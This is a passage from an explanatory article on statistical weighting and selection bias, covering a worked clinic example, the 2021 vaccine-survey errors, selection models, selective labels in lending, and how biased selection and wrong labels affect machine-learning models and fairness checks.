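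Boeken and colleagues trace weighting observations to Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. In a survey, the usual weight is one divided by a person's chance of selection. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, explain that this weight can be read as the number of people in the population whom the respondent represents. Each clinic record from A represents 7,000 / 900, or about 7.8 people, and each record from B represents 30. The weights of the ill add up to 700 + 600 = 1,300 people, or 13% of 10,000. These weights are ten times the importance weights because the population is ten times the size of the sample, but multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change an average.

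The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of a total is design unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the survey might have drawn equals the true total. This holds whatever the connection between illness and group membership, because the survey's designers set the chances of selection themselves. The clinic did not choose its patients, so it works out their chances afterwards from the census. Its method is close to what survey researchers call post-stratification, in which they sort respondents into groups of known size and scale the weights until the weighted totals match those sizes. Post-stratification needs the independence assumption that random selection would have guaranteed. Real surveys also need it when some of the selected people decline to answer.

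### What stays fixed when the data shift

Machine-learning researchers classify mismatches between training and target distributions by what they assume stays the same. Ge, Tang and colleagues study covariate shift in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023), and Asiaee and Aryan contrast label shift with subpopulation shift.

| | What changes | What stays fixed | What sets the weight |
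|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, such as ages | How often people with the same inputs have the outcome | The input's share of the target divided by its share of the training data |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | The mix of inputs among people with the same outcome | The same ratio for the outcome |
| Subpopulation shift | The sizes of the groups | Inputs and outcomes within each group | The same ratio for the group |

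The clinic has a subpopulation shift. If its model takes group membership as an input, this is also a covariate shift, because people with the same inputs are equally likely to be ill in the files and in the population. If the inputs don't identify each patient's group, the shift changes how often patients with the same inputs are ill.

Choosing the wrong category can produce weights that look right. Suppose the clinic knows that 13% of the population is ill, sees a rate of 11% in its files, and assumes label shift. It would give ill patients a weight of 1.18 and healthy patients 0.98. The weighted files would show the correct illness rate of 13%, but B would make up only about 10% of them instead of 30%, so B would still have too little influence on a model trained on them.

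We can't tell from the records alone which assumption is right, but knowledge of causes can help. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) associate covariate shift between subgroups with settings where the inputs influence the outcome, and label shift with settings where the outcome produces the inputs. For example, smoking affects the risk of lung disease, so doctors might expect people with the same smoking history to have similar risks in two towns. Flu causes fever, so in an epidemic the share of people with flu may rise while the symptoms of those who have it stay the same.

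### The price in variance

When records carry unequal weights, the heaviest ones dominate the average, and chance differences among them matter more. Survey researchers summarise this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The clinic's weights sum to 1,000, and their squares sum to 900 × 0.7778² + 100 × 3², or about 1,444. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,444, or about 692. Asiaee and Aryan's bound on a model's error contains the reciprocal of this number. They square each group's share of the total weight, divide by the group's number of records and add the results. For the clinic, that gives 0.3² / 100 + 0.7² / 900, which is about 0.00144, or 1/692.

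The figure is approximate because it treats outcomes as equally variable in both groups, but weighting does reduce precision. The standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of the estimated illness rate rises from about 1.0 percentage point without weights to about 1.4 with them. However, the unweighted estimate is also off by 2 points on average. Counting both kinds of error, the typical error is about 2.2 points without weights and 1.4 with them, so weighting makes the clinic's estimate more accurate.

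With only 100 records, 90 from A and 10 from B, weighting would raise the typical error from about 3.7 points to about 4.4, because the noise from ten heavily weighted people would outweigh the 2-point bias. Like Asiaee and Aryan, Holstege and colleagues find that weaker weights usually do better when the sample is limited. Using weaker weights for this reason doesn't change the target population. The clinic would accept a little bias to get a more accurate estimate for it.

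### Heavier records and new records

Most of the noise in the clinic's weighted estimate comes from the 100 people in B. Weighting can't reduce it, because counting their records three times adds no information about B. The clinic's estimate of B's illness rate is 20%, with a standard error of 4 points, whether each record counts once or a hundred times.

Collecting 286 more records from B, by contrast, would bring B to 30% of the files and reduce its standard error to about 2 points. The weights would all be close to one, and the effective sample size would rise by nearly 600, to about 1,286. But if the clinic collected those records from more people who live nearby, it would get a precise estimate of the rate for nearby people rather than for B as a whole.

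Language-model developers face the same limit when one kind of text is scarce. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed scarce text with plentiful general text in more than 2,000 training runs. Raising the scarce text's share means repeating it. If a developer has 50 million tokens of German (a token is a word or part of a word) and wants German to be 10% of a run of 10 billion tokens, the model must train on the German text 20 times.

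Sedova and colleagues found that repetition helped at first and then did harm. The error on new German text fell, levelled off and, if the repetition went far enough, began to rise as the model memorised its examples. The best number of repetitions grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, well above the limit of about four that developers had taken from research on repeating an entire data set. They attribute the difference to the fresh general text, which slows memorisation. They describe the value of repeated text with a formula:

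effective data = D × [1 + k × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/k))]

D is the amount of distinct text, r is the number of times the model trains on it, and k is a constant fitted to the results. The first few repetitions count for almost as much as new text, but the total never exceeds (1 + k) × D, a limit that rises with the amount of distinct text.

They also compared repeating the best text with accepting more text of slightly lower quality. After 30 billion training tokens, a model trained on the top 1% of documents had a loss of 2.80 on the target text, while one trained on a broader selection from roughly the top 10% had a loss of 2.33. The broader selection contained more distinct text, so training repeated it less.

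### When the right model needs no weights

Even correct weights may not improve a model. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) showed that, under covariate shift, ordinary unweighted training is best in large samples if the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters describes the true relationship between inputs and outcome. If no setting does, the best weights in large samples are the ratios of the target distribution to the training distribution.

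Suppose the risk of an illness is 2% at age 20, 5% at age 50 and 20% at age 80, and a clinic fits a straight line to risk by age. In the clinic's files, 45% of people are 20, 45% are 50 and 10% are 80, but the three ages are equally common in the population. No straight line passes through all three points, so the line must be wrong for at least one age, and the weights affect how large the error is at each age.

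| Age | True risk | Line fitted without weights | Line fitted with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 50 | 5% | 7.5% | 9% |
| 80 | 20% | 14.3% | 18% |

Weighting makes the predictions better for the oldest people and worse for everyone else, but the average squared error in the population falls from about 13 to 8. If the true risk at age 50 were 11%, all three points would lie on one line. A large sample would then give that line with either set of weights, so weighting would only add noise.

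Ge and colleagues extended Shimodaira's result to finite samples. They proved that for a broad class of correctly specified models under covariate shift, no method can improve on unweighted training by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For misspecified models, they showed that weighted training is the best available method in certain worst cases, as long as the weights have an upper limit.

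They suggest that correct specification is becoming a more realistic assumption because large models can represent almost any relationship. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) is more cautious and treats misspecification as something that happens in practice. Ge and colleagues themselves cite a proof that unweighted training can be suboptimal for kernel methods, a flexible family of models whose complexity can grow with the data. So even a flexible model may still need weights.

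These results also assume that people with the same inputs face the same risk in both distributions. This assumption fails for the clinic's model that must give every patient the same probability of illness, so that model still needs weights. Making the model more flexible wouldn't help, because it has no input that identifies who is in B.

### Deep networks that fit every example

Deep neural networks raise a separate problem, because many have enough parameters to classify every training example correctly. Example weights determine how a model trades off errors on different examples, so they have little effect when a network makes no training errors.

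Byrd and Lipton tested this by training networks to distinguish 5,000 pictures of cats from 5,000 pictures of dogs. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many new pictures the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had almost vanished. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a given test picture. Networks with the same class weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time, so changing the weights made no more difference than changing the starting point. A language model trained to recognise paraphrases behaved similarly, although its predictions took over 100 passes to settle.

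The explanation comes from earlier theory about simpler networks. Once a network separates the classes, it can keep lowering its loss by making its scores larger, without moving the boundary between the classes. In the usual loss function, multiplying a well-classified example's loss by 256 has almost the same effect as shifting its score by the logarithm of 256, about 5.5. That shift matters less as the scores grow, so the boundary ends up depending on where the closest examples of each class lie, and not on their weights.

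Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the weights' effect, as expected under this explanation. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training but does not penalise large parameters, had no such effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals, also restored some of the effect, but they could not establish why. This makes it harder to match a census by weighting, because the influence of a weight of 3 depends on settings unrelated to the population.

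A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached consistent conclusions. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal theory of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to Kimura and Hino, under that theory weights still have some influence on how well a network generalises when training stops after a limited number of steps.

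In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026), Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain why weights help early in training. They trained a small network to recognise four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, a network learns distinctions between common classes first because they account for more of the variation in the labels. Weights bring the learning speeds closer together, but the model ends up the same with or without them.

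Many developers now retrain only the last layer of a large network, which leaves far fewer parameters to adjust. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weighting still works there if the weights account for the number of parameters per example. Their formula gives the weight that minimises the error on whichever of two classes does worse. When the rare class makes up 20% of the data, its usual weight is 80 / 20 = 4. With one parameter for every five examples, the formula gives 7. With two or more parameters for every five examples, no weight makes the errors equal. They derived the formula for idealised data, but the best weight also rose as examples became scarcer in tests on photographs of faces.

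A weight of 7 serves to equalise errors, so it doesn't indicate how common the rare class is. Byrd and Lipton suggested discarding examples from the larger class instead of weighting, and doing so did change their networks' predictions. But in the same study of last-layer retraining, Stromberg and colleagues found that well-chosen weights gave lower error than discarding, especially when data were limited.

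The fading effect seems less of a concern when developers train large language models from scratch. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes the weights on different kinds of text as shaping what a model knows, and in the experiments by Sedova and colleagues, the share of German text clearly affected performance in German. The weights probably still matter because these models don't fit their training data perfectly. Most sentences can continue in several ways, and a model may see most of its text only once.

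So the weights a developer announces are weak evidence of what a model learned. If the clinic trains a large network until it fits all 1,000 records, weights of 0.78 and 3 may barely change what it learns. The same is true if the board sets the weights to favour B, which might have no effect on any patient.

### Testing on the target population

Developers can use the same weights to evaluate a finished model. Suppose one model is wrong about 5% of people in A and 20% in B, while another is wrong about 7% in each. On test records drawn from the clinic's files, the first has an error of 6.5% and looks better than the second. With weights, its error is 9.5%, and the second model is the better choice for the population. This works for a network even if the weights did not affect its training, because they are only used to average errors the network has already made.

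Pfohl and colleagues also use weights to compare groups. If a model makes more errors in B than in A, a developer can weight B's test records to match A's mix of ages and see how much of the gap remains. Some gap is to be expected even in a good model, because outcomes may be harder to predict in one group than the other. Equal error rates are therefore an unreliable sign that a model is fair.

Weighted evaluation depends on the same conditions as weighted training. Boeken and colleagues compared weighted test errors with true errors across 27,500 simulated data sets. Even when the weights used the true chances of entry, a combination of weighting and repeated regression had the lowest weighted test error, at 0.77, compared with 1.25 for repeated regression alone. Their true errors were 4.98 and 2.01. Some simulated populations included cases with almost no chance of entering the data. The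 combined method made its worst errors on these cases, but the test records contained hardly any of them. Boeken and colleagues conclude that testing on an unbiased random sample would be much more reliable.

For the clinic, that would mean choosing people at random from the whole population and finding out whether each is ill. If those chosen take part, the model's error on them estimates its error in the population without any assumptions about who visits the clinic. The clinic could compare weighted and unweighted models on the sample to learn whether weighting had helped. The sample would also include housebound people and people who live far away in their true proportions.

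Such a test has limits. A random sample of 200 people would include about 60 from B, of whom about 12 would be ill. If the model missed 3 of the 12, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. A good result also wouldn't prove that the weights were correct, since a correctly specified model can do well with the wrong weights. The result would apply only to the population as it was when the clinic drew the sample.

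A test set also cannot establish that the clinic chose the right target. If the board assembled a test set that gave B the share the board had chosen, a low error would show that the model does well by the board's standard. A random sample of residents would measure the error across the population. Different models could do best on the two test sets, and the clinic would still have to decide which error to reduce.

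## When inclusion in the data depends on the outcome

Weights based on group membership worked for the clinic because its records from B contained ill and healthy people in the right proportions. Suppose instead that the illness is exhausting, so ill members of B enter the records at half the rate of healthy ones. B has 600 ill members and 2,400 healthy ones. If 100 members of B enter the records, about 11 are ill and 89 are healthy, so B appears to be 11.1% ill instead of 20%.

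The clinic can still match the census by weighting B by 3 and everyone else by 0.78, which restores B to 30% of the data. But the weighted illness rate is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 11.1%, or 10.3%, while the true rate is 13%. The unweighted rate is 10.1%, so weighting removes less than a tenth of the error.

These data are missing not at random, because illness affects who is included in the data even within B. An unrecorded factor that causes both illness and absence from the files, such as poverty, could have the same effect.

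Correct weights exist, but to calculate them the clinic would have to know how many ill people B has, which is what it wants to estimate. The overall chance of entering the files is 10%, compared with about 1.85% for B's ill members and 3.7% for its healthy ones. Dividing 10% by each of those two chances gives weights of 5.4 and 2.7, which turn the 100 records into 60 ill people and 240 healthy ones.

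### Why the records cannot reveal the gap

Let k be an ill person's chance of entering the files divided by a healthy person's chance, and let the odds of illness be the number of ill people divided by the number of healthy ones. Then

odds in the files = k × odds in the population

The odds in B's records are 1 to 8. Different values of k lead from those records to very different populations.

| k | Chance of entry if ill | Chance of entry if healthy | True illness rate in B | True rate overall |
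|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.1% | 4.4% | 33.3% | 17% |
| 1/2 | 1.9% | 3.7% | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 3.1% | 5.9% | 8.8% |

Each row would give the clinic the same 100 records, so no analysis of them can show which row is true. A more flexible model wouldn't help, because it would only estimate more exactly that 11.1% of the recorded people are ill. Boeken and colleagues cite a general theorem to this effect, which applies to categorical variables when every kind of person can enter the sample. Under those conditions, the selected sample alone reveals how the outcome depends on the inputs only if entry is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same inputs.

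### Vaccine surveys in 2021

Researchers seldom learn how large such an error was, because they would need a separate count of the whole population. They had one for Covid-19 vaccination in the United States, where the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected reports of the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared these reports with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

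| Survey | Responses | Main weighting variables | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Age, gender, education, race, region, income, party | 4 points |

According to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021), the Facebook survey put vaccine uptake at 70% at the end of May, when the CDC's figure was 53%. The survey was so large that its margin of error was too small to see on a graph. The smallest survey had margins wide enough to contain the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

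The Facebook survey's designers could have reduced its error by choosing different weights. After weighting, only 21% of its respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of US adults, and people with less education were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Household Pulse did weight by education and race, and it was still off by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues suggest that both large surveys may have had too few rural people and the wrong mix of political parties. Neither survey asked about party, so analysts couldn't have weighted by it.

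To separate the effect of the weights from the effect of recruitment, they reweighted a March wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, as in the Facebook survey. Its error rose by 1 point, to 2 points. The Facebook survey's error at the time was 11 points, so most of the difference came from who had answered. Ipsos recruits people by post from a list of addresses and lends tablets to those without internet access. The Facebook survey could reach only active Facebook users, and the Household Pulse could reach only the households for which the Census Bureau had a mobile number or an email address, about 81% of the total.

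Small surveys can fail as well. Bradley and colleagues checked three others, and two missed the CDC's figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared 34 survey estimates of uptake among adults under 60 with official counts. Twenty-nine differed from the counts by more than chance would explain, and 24 of those were too high. Weights generally brought the estimates closer to the counts, but the median error was still 9.8 points with all the available weights.

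### Splitting the error into three parts

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any sample average is the product of three quantities:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that enters the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's outcome and whether that person enters the data. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for every data set, however people entered it.

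In the clinic's group B, f is 100 / 3,000, so √((1 − f)/f) is about 5.39, and σ is 0.4. The correlation between being ill and being in the files is only about −0.041. The error is therefore −0.041 × 5.39 × 0.4, or about −0.089, which is the gap between 11.1% and 20%. This is about the typical error of a random sample of 20 people from B, although the clinic has 100 records.

If B had 3 million members across a country and clinics recorded 100,000 of them, with the same chances of entry as before, the error would still be 8.9 points and the records would still be worth a random sample of about 20. But the usual 95% margin around 11.1% would shrink from about 5% to 17% with 100 records to between 10.9% and 11.3%. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." By the same reasoning, he estimated that answers from 2.3 million voters before the 2016 US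 election would have been worth a random sample of about 400, because Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses in April 2021 were worth a random sample of fewer than 10.

A version of the formula that handles weighted data explains why the census weights reduced the clinic's error so little. Weights can bring the correlation closer to zero, but unequal weights also increase the middle term. In the clinic's whole population of 10,000, weights of 0.78 and 3 move the correlation from about −0.029 to −0.022 but raise the middle term from 3 to 3.67, so the error falls only from 2.9 points to 2.7.

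In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defend the Facebook survey, which they ran. They accept that it overestimated uptake but object that Meng's formula attributes all error to who responded, when some people may have given false answers. They also say they designed the survey to follow trends and compare places, which a steady bias does little to distort. By early May 2021, its ranking of the states by uptake had a correlation of 0.8 with the CDC's. That summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states equally well. Bradley and colleagues reply that the survey also exaggerated how fast uptake was rising.

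The evidence supports each side on a different question. If every state's figure were 15 points too high, the states would still be ranked correctly even though every figure was wrong. Similarly, the clinic could use its files to see whether illness in B was becoming more common, as long as ill people kept entering them at half the rate of healthy ones, but it could not use them to decide how many beds B needs.

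### A selection model

To get from 11.1% to 20%, the clinic needs information that its records do not contain. One approach is to model how people enter the data. James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979) did this with two equations, one for the outcome and one for entry. Each includes unrecorded influences, and the model allows these to be correlated. If they follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), then

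average among those who enter = average in the population + b × λ

The analyst calculates λ from the chance of entry. It is large when few people enter and falls to zero when everyone does. The number b reflects how strongly the unrecorded influences on entry and outcome are correlated.

Heckman's model is for numerical outcomes, so suppose the clinic wants B's average result on a blood test that gives sicker people higher scores. It sends a reminder letter to half of B, chosen at random. Of the people who get a letter, 10% come, and they score 41.2 on average. Of the others, 3.3% come, and they score 38.9. The corresponding values of λ are about 1.76 and 2.23, which gives two equations:

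41.2 = m + 1.76b
38.9 = m + 2.23b

In the solution, b is about −5 and the population average, m, is about 50. The letters brought in people who would otherwise have stayed away, and these people were sicker than the usual visitors. The model uses that difference to estimate how sick the rest of B is.

The letter is useful because it affects whether people come but has no other connection with their scores. Economists call this condition an exclusion restriction. A letter sent at random probably meets it, unless the letter also contains health advice that people follow. Distance from the clinic also affects visits, but it would not meet the condition if people who live far away were sicker. Without a variable that meets the condition, the estimate depends entirely on the assumed bell curve.

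Even with the letter, the estimate for B depends heavily on the assumed curve. If the visitors' average score instead rose in a straight line with the share of people who came, the same two results would imply an average of about 72 for the whole of B. The clinic's data can't show which curve is right, because at least 90% of the people in each half of B never came.

### Follow-up samples, outside totals and bounds

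A follow-up sample relies less on theory. The clinic could choose 200 of the 2,900 absent members of B at random and test them at home. About 41 would be ill, and combining the test results with the files would put B's rate close to 20%. This assumes that the people chosen agree to the test. If ill people were again half as likely to take part, about 11% of those tested would be ill, and the follow-up would seem to confirm the files.

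An outside total can also supply the missing figure. If a national register lists 600 people in B with the illness, the clinic can calculate the weights of 5.4 and 2.7. Bradley and colleagues report that a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC has weighted its Covid surveys to the CDC's count since June 2021, which makes its estimate of vaccine uptake correct by design. But the register must be accurate and use the same definition of the illness as the clinic. The CDC's own counts needed correcting for late reports, which could raise an initial figure by about 5%. Weighting to a total also assumes that the ill people in the files resemble those outside them. If only mild cases reach the clinic, the weighted data will have the right number of ill people but make the illness look milder than it is.

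If the clinic has none of this, it can give lower and upper bounds instead of a single figure. The absent members of B might all be healthy or all be ill, so with no assumptions B's illness rate lies between 0.4% and 97%. If A's rate is 10%, the rate for the whole population lies between 7.1% and 36.1%. A doctor who knows the district might say that ill people are at least half as likely to enter as healthy ones, and at most twice as likely. B's rate would then lie between 5.9% and 20%, and the overall rate between 8.8% and 13%. These narrower bounds are only as reliable as the doctor's claim. If ill people entered at a quarter of the healthy rate, the true overall rate would be 17%, which is outside the bounds.

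Each method therefore adds a factual assumption: that the letter has no effect on health, that people who refuse a test are no sicker than those who accept, that the register is complete, or that k lies between 1/2 and 2. Equal base rates in the two groups would be another such assumption. Any of these assumptions could be false, and the board's view that B deserves more attention is not evidence for any of them.

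### Lenders who see only their own borrowers

Patients mostly decide for themselves whether to enter a clinic's data, but in lending, hiring and policing, someone else decides, often by guessing the outcome. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. This is called the selective labels problem. In *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) worked out what a developer can still learn when the data contain nothing about rejected applicants.

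X stands for an applicant's recorded features, Z for the applicant's group and Y for repayment. P(Y|X,Z) is the chance that someone with given features and group repays, and P(X) is the distribution of features among all applicants. A distribution is recoverable if a developer with unlimited records of past borrowers could work it out for all applicants.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants. Half have high incomes, and 90% of these would repay. The other half have low incomes, and 60% would repay. The bank's software uses only income, which the bank records. It approves 400 of the high earners and 100 of the low earners, choosing by lottery among people with the same income. The files on these 500 borrowers show the correct repayment rates for each group, about 90% and 60%. But 80% of the borrowers have high incomes, compared with 50% of applicants, and the applicants' income distribution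 can't be recovered from the files alone.

Now suppose a loan officer makes the decisions and asks each applicant whether a relative would help in a crisis, but doesn't record the answer. Half of the low earners have such a relative, and 90% of that half would repay, compared with 30% of the rest. The officer approves 100 low earners, all with such a relative, and 90 repay. In the files, low earners now repay as often as high earners. A model trained on these files would predict a 90% repayment rate for all low earners when the true rate is 60%, so P(Y|X,Z) is no longer recoverable either.

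Goel and colleagues derive such results from causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. When the software decides, arrows run from income to both the decision and repayment. Among people with the same income, the decision and repayment are then unrelated, so the borrowers are typical of applicants with that income. When the officer decides, arrows also run from the relative's help to both the decision and repayment, so the two remain related even among people with the same income.

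| What past decisions used | Chance of repayment, given features and group | Mix of features among applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded features only | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| Also an unrecorded feature that affects repayment only through recorded ones | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| Also an unrecorded feature that affects repayment in another way | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |

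If officers also see a software recommendation before deciding, the results are the same. The result in the first row still requires positivity, which would fail if the software rejected every low earner. The results also depend on the direction of the arrows. Suppose a firm hires people using test scores, which depend on both skill and coaching, and the recruiter can tell who had coaching but doesn't record it. Among applicants with the same score, those with coaching are less skilled on average. If the recruiter prefers applicants without coaching, the people hired at a given score will be more skilled on average than all applicants with that score, so the firm's files will be misleading even though coaching doesn't affect skill.

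### Fairness tests on the wrong people

These gaps affect methods meant to make models fair. Demographic parity requires a model to give positive predictions at the same rate in every group, and equal opportunity requires it to correctly identify positive cases at the same rate in every group. A developer who checks either requirement on past borrowers learns whether the model meets it for them, but not whether it will do so for all future applicants.

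Goel and colleagues measured the difference on two data sets, Adult (used to predict income) and COMPAS (used to predict reoffending). They deleted from the training data the people whom a simple model rated least likely to have the favourable outcome, but left the test data complete. They then used the reduced data to run standard fairness methods, which are meant to remove the gap between two groups. The table gives the gap that remained after each method, in percentage points.

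| What the method tried to equalise | Data set | Gap in the reduced training data | Gap in the full test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rates | Adult | 0.7 | 7.3 |
| | COMPAS | 0.2 | 6.1 |
| False negative rates | Adult | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| | COMPAS | 0.6 | 9.9 |
| Rates of positive predictions | Adult | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| | COMPAS | 2.3 | 26.5 |

They also tested a reweighting method, this time comparing its results on the test data with and without the deletions. The gap in true positive rates grew from 2.9 points to 13.3 on Adult and from 1.1 to 22.7 on COMPAS. One method, which they ran only on Adult, was instead slightly fairer on the test data. Its fairness score, where 1 is best, was 0.63 on the reduced training data and 0.68 on the test data, both below its target of 0.8.

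Goel and colleagues made the deletions themselves, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about any real lender. But they deleted people based only on recorded features, which is the easier case in theory, and most of the methods still failed. Decisions based on unrecorded features could do more damage, and nobody could detect it without outcome data for the people who were turned away.

A bank can easily keep some of the missing information by storing rejected applications, which would give it P(X) even though it never learns whether those applicants would have repaid. It can also do without P(X) from old files. Goel and colleagues designed a method for hiring in several rounds that takes only the chance of success from past data and checks the selection rates on the current applicants. In their tests, it chose people about as well as a method given the full mix of features.

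Learning about repayment itself costs more. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) describes policies that give every applicant some chance of approval. Because the bank sets those chances, it knows the correct weights and doesn't have to assume anything about what its officers noticed. If it approved 1 in 20 of the people it would normally reject, it could count each approved applicant 20 times. It would lose money on those who defaulted. Such large weights also make the estimates noisy, which the paper's method reduces by also learning from applicants whose outcomes are unknown.

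### When a selector's bias reverses

Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that, under certain conditions, the more biased a selector is against a group, the more favourable a model trained on the selector's decisions becomes to that group. Many people expect such a model to repeat the prejudice instead ("bias in, bias out").

Suppose applicants from two groups have identical CVs. A manager interviews them and can tell how likely each is to do well in the job. In both groups, a third have a 30% chance, a third have 60% and a third have 90%, so the average is 60%. The manager doesn't record these estimates. From the favoured group the manager hires everyone with a chance of at least 50%, but from the disfavoured group only those with at least 80%. Hires from the favoured group do well 75% of the time, and those from the disfavoured group 90% of the time. A model trained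 on the firm's employees would therefore rate new applicants from the disfavoured group higher, though applicants from both groups are equally likely to do well.

If the manager had treated both groups alike, the model would have predicted 75% for each. Because the manager demanded more of one group, the few selected from it were unusually successful, and the model predicts the same success rate for everyone in that group with the same CV.

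The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model learns from outcomes, and only from those of the people selected.
- The selector has information that the data lack, and uses it to judge both groups equally well.
- The bias takes the form of a higher or lower threshold for one group.
- The recorded outcomes are correct for both groups.
- The model knows each person's group or can infer it from other features.
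- The developer does not correct for selection.

Rambachan and Roth show that the result holds even if the selector's judgements contain some random error, but it can fail under other changes. If the manager couldn't judge one group's applicants from their interviews and hired from that group by lottery, its members would do well 60% of the time, and the model would rate them below a group whose best applicants the manager could identify. If group membership is hidden from the model and other features reveal it only partly, the effect can be in either direction.

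What the model predicts matters as much as how the manager behaves. Many firms train hiring models to predict whom a manager would choose, and some medical models treat people without a test result as healthy. Changing the prediction target in this way produces very different results for the same applicants.

| What the model predicts | Training data | Favoured group | Disfavoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
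| Doing well in the job | People hired | 75% | 90% |
| Being hired | All applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Being hired and doing well | All applicants | 50% | 30% |

In the first row, the manager's prejudice affects only who is in the data, but in the last two rows it is part of the outcome, so the model learns it.

Rambachan and Roth also ran simulations with records of police stops in New York from 2008 to 2013. Here prejudice makes black pedestrians more likely to enter the data, because prejudiced officers search them on weaker suspicion. Such searches find contraband less often, so a model trained on them predicts a lower risk for black people. Rambachan and Roth treated the officers' stated reasons as the unrecorded information and discarded searches to create different degrees of bias. As the bias grew, fewer black pedestrians fell in the riskier half of the model's predictions. When the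 model instead predicted whether officers would search someone, more black pedestrians fell in the upper half as the bias grew.

The theorem compares a more biased selector with a less biased one. It does not show that the resulting model treats the disfavoured group well, or even better than the other group, since the groups may differ in other ways. A favourable prediction can also be inaccurate. In the hiring example, the manager's prejudice raises the model's estimate for the disfavoured group from 75% to 90%, further from the true 60%. By the same reasoning, a manager who lowered the threshold for a group to help it could produce data that lead a model to rate the group lower.

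So evidence that a selector was prejudiced does not show which way a model trained on the results will err, and "bias in, bias out" does not hold as a general rule. To undo past discrimination, a developer might count the disfavoured group's employees more heavily, so that the group matches its share of applicants, but the prediction would stay at 90%. If the developer instead assumed that prejudice had lowered the group's ratings, and counted its successful employees twice to compensate, the prediction would rise to about 95%.

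## Wrong labels and substitute outcomes

Even when a dataset includes the right people, the outcomes recorded for them can be wrong. A patient can be ill without a diagnosis, and a burglar can escape arrest. Machine-learning researchers call a recorded outcome a label, and data have label bias when the labels are systematically wrong for one group.

In the clinic's original files, 20 of the 100 people from B are ill. If the clinic's doctors recognise the illness in every patient from A who has it, but in only half of those from B, the files will show only 10 ill people from B. Illness will then appear to affect 10% of each group, so the estimate for the population will be 10% with or without the census weights, although the true rate is 13%. Reweighting can't correct this, because it gives B's wrong and right labels the same weight, which leaves B's apparent illness rate at 10%.

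Extra weight can also make a model worse. Suppose 200 of the recorded patients have a certain cough, 180 from A and 20 from B, and half of them in each group are ill. The doctors record 90 of the coughing patients from A as ill but only 5 of those from B. A model given the cough but not the group as input learns that a coughing patient has a 47.5% chance of being ill. With weights of 0.78 for A and 3 for B, it learns 42.5%. If the clinic left B out of the training data, the model would learn 50%, which is right for both groups. This works only because coughing patients are equally likely to be ill in A and B.

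The clinic could instead use weights that depend on both the group and the label, a kind of repair that Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl have studied mathematically. As in the hiring example, if the clinic knew how many cases its doctors had missed, it could return B's illness rate to 20% by giving a weight of 2 to B's patients labeled "ill" and 0.89 to those labeled "healthy". But the ten missed patients would still be labeled "healthy", and the weighted records would show illness in 43% of B's coughing patients instead of 50%.

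### Removing people and flipping labels

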